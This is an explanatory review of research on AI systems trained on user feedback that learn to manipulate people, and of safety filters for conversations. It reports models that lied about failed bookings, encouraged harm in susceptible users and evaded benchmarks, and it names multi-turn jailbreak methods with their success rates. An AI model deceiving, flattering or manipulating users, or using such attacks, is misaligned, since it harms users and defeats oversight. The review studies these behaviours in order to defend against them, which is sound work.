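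| Situation | Replies per conversation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-like chat is tempted by something harmful | 1 | To encourage it |
| A booking fails, which the user can't see | 2 | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | 2 | To leave out the risks |
| A user asks a political question | 1 | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

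Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues then ran the therapy-like chats with only 2 per cent of users susceptible, meaning that those users rated harmful encouragement highly. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to those users and appropriate advice to everyone else. It could identify the susceptible users from descriptions in the conversation, even when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

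Such targeting is hard to detect. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13 per cent chance of including no susceptible users. Standard benchmarks for toxicity and *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the facts, showed no difference between the original model and one trained on users of whom 2 per cent were susceptible. Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about them.

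The remedies only partly worked. Adding safety datasets, up to 75 per cent of the training data, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved benchmark scores. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. In the booking task, though, this filtering led the trained model to replace lies about successful bookings with subtle attempts to discourage the user from taking the trip, which are harder to detect.

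These results fit the three premises only loosely. In the therapy-like chats and political questions, each conversation had a single reply, so the model could not gain by changing the user first and collecting the reward later. It exploited a weakness the user already had. Only the case of the user who is unsure about trying something harmful resembles the video example, because a good experience with the harmful thing led to better ratings later in the conversation. Shortening the horizon would therefore not have prevented most of the harm. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the harm did not increase significantly.

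The study is good evidence that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation. It is weak evidence of how often commercial training does so, because it had no real users and its models, which included Google's Gemma-2 with up to 27 billion parameters, are small by current standards.

### Evidence from real users

The best-known commercial case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* reports that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The model became so flattering that the company withdrew the update. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports that, according to OpenAI, the changes had weakened its primary reward signal. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together may have caused the flattery, so the case doesn't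 isolate the effect of the ratings.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and will give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should reduce flattery that users soon tire of. It also lengthens the horizon, and in the video example a longer horizon made it worthwhile to shift the user's taste.

Another developer avoided training directly on such signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chatbots in production, reports that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, so a model of their ratings learns to favour flattery. The developer now uses predicted ratings only to help rank candidate replies. This optimises for the ratings less strongly than training on them directly, but a reply that exploits the user can still rank first.

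Experiments with people support the first two premises. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model were less willing to repair it. They also trusted the model more, rated its replies more highly and were more likely to say they would use it again. Training a system on ratings or return visits would therefore reward the replies that made people less willing to repair the conflict.

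Records of ordinary use provide similar evidence. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it could disempower users, for example by confirming a belief that others were persecuting them or by scripting personal messages that they sent word for word. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them, and this potential became more common over time. According to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations continued for more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. This correlation does not show that romantic messages prolong conversations, since people who want a long conversation may also be more likely to want romance.

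None of this proves that training on feedback created the sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes earlier evidence as mostly observational and sets out a mechanism: if people who compare replies favour agreement, the learned reward inherits that bias, and optimising against the reward amplifies it. But *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found sycophancy in models before any feedback training, and another that could not reproduce that result with OpenAI's models. Feedback may strengthen a tendency that the model learned from ordinary text.

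### The assistance game

A different approach is to make the person's goals the objective, and treat their reactions only as evidence of those goals. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formulated this as a game, now usually called an *assistance game*, in which a person and a machine share one reward:

r(s, h, u; θ)

Here θ stands for what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the machine starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates these probabilities by watching what the person does. Both receive the same reward, so the machine does best by learning θ and acting on it.

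In a model by Fern and colleagues, a machine infers a person's hidden goal but treats the person as part of the environment. A later model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treats the person as a second decision-maker, who can choose actions in order to teach the machine. In their example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48, two paperclips are worth slightly more than one of each. But making two paperclips could lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 46.8 in total, whereas making one of each can teach it to make 50 of each, worth 50.

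- If the person acts as though alone, they make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot infers a strong preference and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. The total is 47.84.
- If the person makes one of each, worth 1, the robot infers that both matter and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total is 51.

The person gives up 0.04 to show the robot what they want, and gains 3.2 because the robot then chooses better. A model that assumes the person follows a fixed rule leaves out the person's reason to teach the robot.

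In the video example, let θ be the user's original taste. Two documentaries are then worth 12 and two clips are worth 4, however long she watches. Making her watch more clips does not increase the machine's reward, because the reward no longer depends on her reactions.

For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier studies had around ten possible goals or fewer, and scales the method to an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The outcome of a larger game still depends on how the machine interprets the person's choices.

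### When the machine misreads choices

Suppose an assistant's model of people gives them a 90 per cent chance of picking the kind of video they value. A user values documentaries, but she is usually tired in the evening and picks clips 60 per cent of the time. If the assistant starts with even odds, then after six clips and four documentaries its odds that she values clips are 9⁶/9⁴, or 81 to 1. After a hundred evenings in the same proportion, they exceed 10¹⁹ to 1. More data raises the assistant's confidence in the wrong answer, and it then recommends clips to serve a goal she doesn't have.

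*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster way to solve assistance games that also drops the assumption that people act rationally. A designer can therefore include tiredness in the model, but has to know about it first. Choices alone may not reveal it, since someone who prefers documentaries but watches clips when tired can make the same choices as a rested person who prefers clips.

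### Preferences that the machine can change

The original definition also assumes that θ never changes. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets θ change from round to round, but fixes the whole sequence before the game begins. In this model, the assistant has no incentive to change the person's preferences because it cannot affect them, but a real assistant that talks to someone every day may well change what they want.

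Once θ can change, the designer has to choose which version to optimise for. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper compares eight answers, and several of them give different results for the video example. If each video is scored by the user's taste at that moment, two clips score 14 and two documentaries score 12. If every video is scored by her final taste, the clips score 24 and the documentaries 12. Under her original taste, the clips score 4 and the documentaries 12.

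Optimising for people's original preferences can lock them into the views they started with, although it may seem the safe choice. If someone already believed conspiracy theories, the assistant would keep them believing. It can also influence people in ways they come to regret. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. By his original preferences, the assistant should encourage him to become a poet and then keep him from quitting.

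The most cautious of the eight answers allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. This rules out turning the documentary viewer into a clip viewer. But in many cases where preferences conflict, it forbids the machine from doing anything. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight either permits undesirable influence or is too risk-averse.

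The numbers are not enough to determine which answer is right. Every figure in the table would be the same if the system showed chamber music instead of political clips, and the user found it dull at first and then loved it. Many people would call that second taste an improvement. To tell education from manipulation, the designer has to judge which changes are legitimate.

### Does an agent model remove the incentive?

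A learning system has an incentive to change people if its reward depends on something it can change in them, even when it models them as agents. A recommender rewarded for minutes watched still gains by shifting users' tastes when it models them as agents with goals, and that model lets it plan the shift instead of finding it by chance. The car that merged in front of a driver because it predicted that the driver would brake used an agent model in the same way.

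*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for systems that learn what each user wants, but acknowledges a risk of manipulation. Such a system also learns which arguments and emotional appeals work on that user, and could gradually shift their preferences in a commercially useful direction.

It is less clear how much a better model of the user helps a system persuade them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence on personalised persuasion as mixed, with some studies finding a gain of about 3 percentage points and others little or none. Training a model on whether it convinced people does make it more persuasive. How often a model uses manipulative tactics may not match how much it changes people's beliefs and decisions, so *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures the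 two separately, in experiments on public policy, finance and health in three countries.

An assistance game removes the direct reward for changing people, provided that θ is fixed and the machine interprets their choices correctly, but it doesn't guarantee that people stay as they were. Krueger and colleagues note that a behaviour can still occur incidentally after the incentive for it has gone. A recommender with no incentive to narrow someone's interests may still narrow them by showing only items it already predicts with confidence that they will like. To rule that out, a designer would have to limit the system's influence on people directly.

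## Worst-case safety analysis for conversations

In 2024, Bajcsy and Fisac proposed that a limit on the influence of chatbots and other AI systems can take the same form as the limit on how close a robot may come to a person. They separate people's *values*, which a system should serve as well as it can, from their *needs*, which it must never violate. They put values in the reward, where gains can offset losses, and treat needs as constraints. A system is safe if the user's critical needs stay satisfied at all times.

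A worst-case safety check on a conversation has to look several messages ahead, because a harmless reply can lead to harm later. Most checks on language models judge one output at a time. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) argues that such checks may detect an unsafe outcome only once the model is committed to it. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) points out that many safety tests also still score single turns, even though attackers use the whole conversation.

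### The world, the person's mind and the assistant's representation

Bajcsy and Fisac's state has three parts:

- s, the state of the world, such as what is in the microwave or the bank account
- m, the person's beliefs and intentions
- z, the assistant's internal representation of the situation, such as the numbers a language model computes from the conversation so far

The assistant has direct access only to z. Its action u can be a sentence or an online operation, and the person's action h can be a message, a rating or a purchase. The assistant may also observe something of the outside world, o, for instance through a web search. Its representation then changes by the rule

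z(t+1) = f(z(t), u(t), h(t), o(t))

The action bound A(z) contains everything the person might do next, given what the assistant represents about them.

The *privileged failure set* F* contains the combinations of s and m that violate a critical need, such as injury, financial ruin, social exclusion or psychological harm. The *inferred failure set* F contains the representations z in which the assistant judges that such a failure may have occurred. A driver-assistance system can detect a collision directly, but a chatbot that makes a racist remark may not detect how the remark affected the reader.

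Bajcsy and Fisac suggest four sources for the contents of F. Designers can write universal rules, or draw on the common sense that a language model has learned from its training data. Users can state their own needs, such as a severe allergy. The system might also infer an unstated need, for example from signs that a topic is connected with a past trauma.

### The child and the metal bowl

In their main example, a chatbot helps a child prepare food. Telling the child to take a bowl is harmless in itself, but the child may choose a metal one and put it in the microwave, where it can spark and start a fire. A filter should therefore change the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

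Whether that is enough depends on the action bound. The table considers three bounds, each wider than the one before.

| Assistant's first message | Child waits for each instruction and answers truthfully | Child may start the microwave without waiting | Child may also ignore the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take a bowl" | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| "Take a microwave-safe bowl" | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |

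If the child waits, the assistant can still ask what the bowl is made of before it mentions the microwave. A child who knows how to make popcorn may not wait for the question. If the child may ignore the message, no wording is safe, just as no distance is safe for a robot near a person who can move at any speed. The second message also assumes that the child knows which bowls are microwave-safe.

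Bajcsy and Fisac gave the language model GPT-4 a transcript in which an assistant had told a child to microwave popcorn in a covered bowl for four minutes. They asked whether the user might have been harmed, and GPT-4 pointed out that the bowl might not be microwave-safe. Bajcsy and Fisac offer this as anecdotal evidence that models can recognise common-sense hazards. A filter would have to recognise the hazard several messages earlier, before the child chose a bowl.

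### The filter theorem

The proposed filter works like a robot's. Its *fallback policy* π tries only to avoid failure, and its *monitor* Δ(z, u) gives a negative number if the fallback could no longer keep the system safe after the assistant took action u. The theorem is:

If Δ(z(0), π(z(0))) ≥ 0, and h(t) is in A(z(t)) at every t, then z(t) is outside F at every t ≥ 0.

This holds whatever the assistant would otherwise have said. It also holds for any fallback, provided that the monitor correctly predicts whether the fallback will succeed. With a poor fallback, the filter simply has to intervene more often. The best possible fallback comes from solving a game against an imagined adversary who chooses the person's actions:

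V(z) = max_u min_h min{ ℓ(z), E[V(f(z, u, h, o))] }, with h limited to A(z)

Here ℓ(z) is the safety margin, which is negative when z is in F, and E is the average over what the assistant may observe next.

That average creates a problem for the theorem. Suppose that after a reply, the next observation leaves V at 1 with 90 per cent probability and at −1 with 10 per cent. The average is 0.8, so a monitor based on this equation accepts the reply, although one time in ten it leads to a state outside the safe set. To keep z outside F at *every* t, the monitor has to allow for the worst observation as well as the worst human action.

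### From the representation to the person

The theorem guarantees that the assistant's representation, z, stays outside the inferred failure set, F, which is weaker than guaranteeing that the child is unhurt. If the child puts a metal bowl in the microwave and types "done", z may stay outside F while the bowl sparks. Similarly, if a rule against causing distress is checked only against the assistant's representation, an assistant that cannot represent distress will satisfy the rule in every conversation, even when it upsets the user.

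Protecting the person takes two further conditions:

1. The true state of the world and of the person's mind is always among the states that the assistant considers possible, given z.
2. F contains every z for which at least one of those possible states is a real failure.

If both hold, a real failure would put z in F, which the theorem rules out. Bajcsy and Fisac's definition of F satisfies the second condition because it includes every z in which the system *may* have failed. But an assistant can rarely rule out that a stranger is ill, penniless or in despair. Under a strict reading of the definition, z would be in F from the first message and the theorem would never apply. A designer could instead include z in F only when the probability of harm exceeds, say, 1 per cent, but the guarantee for the person would then be statistical.

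The conditions are easiest to meet for financial harm, because an assistant can read a bank balance. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopping assistant that must keep the user's balance above their monthly cost of living. The margin is the balance minus that amount. This threshold still allows large losses. Someone with £20,000 who needs £1,500 a month could lose £15,000 on the assistant's advice and still have a margin of £3,500. A designer who regards that loss as a failure has to add a limit on losses.

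Psychological harm has no comparable unit. It can build up over weeks, people may hide it, and the same remark may hurt one reader and amuse another. A designer can train a classifier to detect signs of it, but the theorem then covers only harm that the classifier detects.

### "Any conceivable human behavior"

Bajcsy and Fisac argue that an AI system should be required to stay safe under "any conceivable human behavior". But their bound on human actions can either include everything a person could do or leave out knowingly reckless acts.

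People can hurt themselves after any reply, so no state of a conversation is safe if the bound includes everything they might do. If the bound excludes knowing self-harm, the guarantee leaves out some of the people who most need protection. One case motivating the proposal is a chatbot that fuelled a person's thoughts of self-harm, and someone in that position may fully understand the consequences. It makes little sense to treat a suicidal user as a rule-breaker whose injury doesn't count, even though guarantees for automated cars also exclude behaviour that breaks a norm.

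A designer could try to count only harm the assistant contributed to. Whether the assistant failed would then depend on what the person would have done after a different reply, which no one can observe.

The bound also depends on z, so it can be too narrow if the assistant misjudges the person. If a child claims to know all about metal and microwaves, the assistant might rule out the metal bowl, much as a car can rule out a Segway when its rider is moving slowly.

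Bajcsy and Fisac suggest prompting a language model to produce varied, even hostile, human responses and building the bound from them. This is a practical way to find possibilities that a designer would miss, but rare reactions may not appear in the samples. If the model produces a certain reaction once in 1,000 samples on average, there is a 37 per cent chance that it won't appear in the first 1,000.

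### The user as opponent and as the person at risk

The imagined adversary in the game chooses the user's actions, even though the filter is supposed to protect the user. This is no contradiction, just as it isn't for a pedestrian near a robot. But much of what a user does in a conversation is provide information, so the worst case includes the user lying.

Suppose the assistant asks what the bowl is made of. A truthful answer makes the next instruction safer, but if the bound allows false answers, the adversary says "glass" whatever the bowl is made of, and the question is useless. The assistant would then have to give advice that is safe for every bowl or not mention the microwave. Questions help only if the designer assumes the child answers truthfully, which is reasonable for a child who wants popcorn but not for someone trying to extract instructions for a bomb.

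The failure set also needs to be different for the would-be bomb-maker, because the people at risk are outside the conversation. A single bound wide enough to cover both users would make the assistant distrust the child's answers. Designers could instead analyse each kind of danger separately and assume honest answers only where a lie would mainly endanger the person telling it.

Bajcsy and Fisac say that predicting all plausible reactions to a message, without estimating how likely each one is, makes the predictions harder to exploit for manipulation because they don't single out the most likely ones. But they also warn that malicious or reckless developers could use the same research on feedback between people and AI to exploit users.

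### When refusing does harm

A language model's usual fallback is to refuse. If a child's metal bowl is sparking in the microwave, a refusal leaves the child to deal with the danger alone, whereas telling the child to switch the microwave off could help. Some people are also already in an emergency when they start a conversation, and no reply is certain to save them. The initial check then fails and the theorem guarantees nothing, although a good reply may matter most in these conversations.

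Pandya and colleagues built a filter called ReGuard, designed to recover from danger instead of refusing. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, by trial and error in simulators that reported outcomes such as collisions. Their version of the value function has no human opponent, so any people are part of the environment. In a footnote, they mention the worst-case version for an assistant that is uncertain about the true state.

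In one test, the model steered a simulated car between obstacles using only a written description of the scene. ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3 per cent of runs, compared with 39.5 per cent for GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning and 85.2 per cent for a controller with exact knowledge of the scene. But ReGuard's monitor detected only 56 per cent of the actions after which its own fallback would fail, while the theorem requires it to detect all of them.

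ReGuard also protected other language models that were driving. A competing guard that could only stop had the lowest failure rate in this test. This was only because the simulation ended whenever the guard stopped, whereas a real car approaching an obstacle at speed would keep moving.

In the financial test, the assistant had to bring a shopping cart's total below $50 before checkout and could remove at most five items. ReGuard and the much larger GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, while the small model without this training succeeded with five. A difference of two carts could easily be due to chance.

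The third test comes closest to a conversation. The assistant gave written advice to another language model, which played a simulated driver and decided how to steer. One version of the driver followed advice only if it seemed particularly urgent.

| Simulated driver | Reached goal, no advice | Reached goal, with advice | Failed, no advice | Failed, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.9% | 64.2% | 54.7% | 25.4% |
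| Follows only urgent advice | 26.4% | 41.6% | 67.8% | 57.1% |

The advice helped both drivers, but more than half the runs with the reluctant driver still failed. Pandya and colleagues had given the assistant the correct steering action, so the test measured how well the assistant could persuade the driver to take it. With the reluctant driver, ReGuard stressed the danger and put the recommended action in capitals. The failure set contained only crashes and leaving the road, so exaggeration would not have counted as a failure. Unless the designer adds dishonesty to the failure set, the filter may manipulate people for their own safety.

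### Barriers against attackers

Other implementations treat the user as an attacker. In a *multi-turn jailbreak*, someone leads a model towards a forbidden answer through a series of innocent-looking questions, for instance by discussing heist films and then asking for a robbery plan. Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, trained a neural network to summarise the conversation as a state x and to score each new message h. The score q(x, h) is positive if the network considers an unsafe reply more likely than any of the safe ratings. Their *barrier function* takes the worst score over a set C of possible messages:

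B(x) = max over h in C of q(x, h) + η

The number η adds a safety margin. If B(x) is negative, the network predicts that no message in C can produce an unsafe reply. Hu and colleagues prove that the model stays safe throughout the conversation if, at every turn, B is negative and would remain negative after any message in C.

C is defined as "all reasonable queries" in the context, which nobody can list. The training messages therefore came from three known attack methods, which were assumed to be the worst possible. In use, the filter scores only the message that has arrived and blocks it if q + η is zero or more. It removes the person's action, whereas Bajcsy and Fisac's filter corrects the assistant's. Removing the person's action works for messages, which a chatbot can ignore, but not for physical actions it cannot prevent, such as a child opening a microwave.

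Automated attackers tested the filter, and GPT-4o judged whether the replies were harmful. When the filter protected GPT-4o itself, the success rate fell from 60 to 3.5 per cent for the ActorAttack method and from 56.5 to 26 per cent for Crescendo. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.4 to 2.6 per cent. The same setting impaired the smaller Llama-3-8B more, lowering its score on a general-knowledge test from 66 to 47 per cent.

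Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested the same method on Llama-3.1-8B with seven kinds of attack.

| Attack | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|
| ICON | 86.7% | 7.5% |
| ActorAttack | 45.0% | 7.5% |
| AMA | 48.3% | 31.7% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 60.0% |
| FITD | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| X-Teaming | 90.8% | 85.8% |
| Chain-of-Attacks | 98.3% | 87.4% |
| Average | 74.9% | 50.6% |

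Hu and colleagues trained the filter on Crescendo attacks but not on ICON attacks, yet it stopped most ICON attacks and few Crescendo attacks. The attacks in C are therefore a poor guide to which attacks the filter will stop. Miah and colleagues tested the filter as a competitor to their own defence and may have tuned it less carefully, but an attacker who can choose the method would still pick one that the filter rarely stops.

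### Filters inside the model

Some filters act while the model is still writing. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, treat writing a reply as a dynamical system in which each new word, or part of a word, is one step. The user supplies only the initial prompt. The model always picks the most probable continuation, so "worst case" means the worst moment in a single predicted reply. The failure set is text that a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets rates as more likely than not to be offensive.

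The more cautious of the two monitors recognised 98 per cent of Llama2-7b's offensive replies and wrongly flagged 25 per cent of its other replies. If 14 per cent of replies are offensive, as Llama2-7b's were on one test set, about six in ten alarms would be false. When an alarm sounds, the filter shifts the model's internal numbers towards safer text. Across five models, this made between 54 and 85 per cent of previously offensive replies inoffensive, but reduced coherence somewhat.

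In one example, a model gave a patient advice on how to stab himself, but after steering it asked him why he wanted to do it. This is promising, but Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that their failure set doesn't cover encouragement of self-harm or misinformation. A calm, polite reply that deepened someone's despair could therefore fall outside the set.

*BarrierSteer* (2026) also applies barrier functions to a model's internal numbers. Replacing the learned, curved boundaries of the safe region with simple linear ones more than tripled the rate of harmful output. Better boundaries help the filter block harmful text, but they cannot show what a reader will do with text that passes.

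### Statistical assurances

Bajcsy and Fisac concede that learned components will probably allow only statistical assurances in the foreseeable future. Even a high-confidence assurance does not rule out extremely rare but catastrophic events. They contrast this with other fields of engineering, where engineers can sometimes prove that a failure is impossible unless a stated assumption is false.

Rare failures add up when a system has many users. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, according to Bajcsy and Fisac. If each had one conversation a week and 1 in 100,000 conversations led to serious harm, there would be 1,000 cases every week. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 independent conversations without a failure.

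The people in those conversations would also have to behave like real users. Pandya and colleagues used a language model with two personas as the driver, Hu and colleagues used attack programs as users, and Karnik and Bansal used fixed prompts. Running more conversations with any of these would not show how often real users, such as frightened children, ignore good advice.
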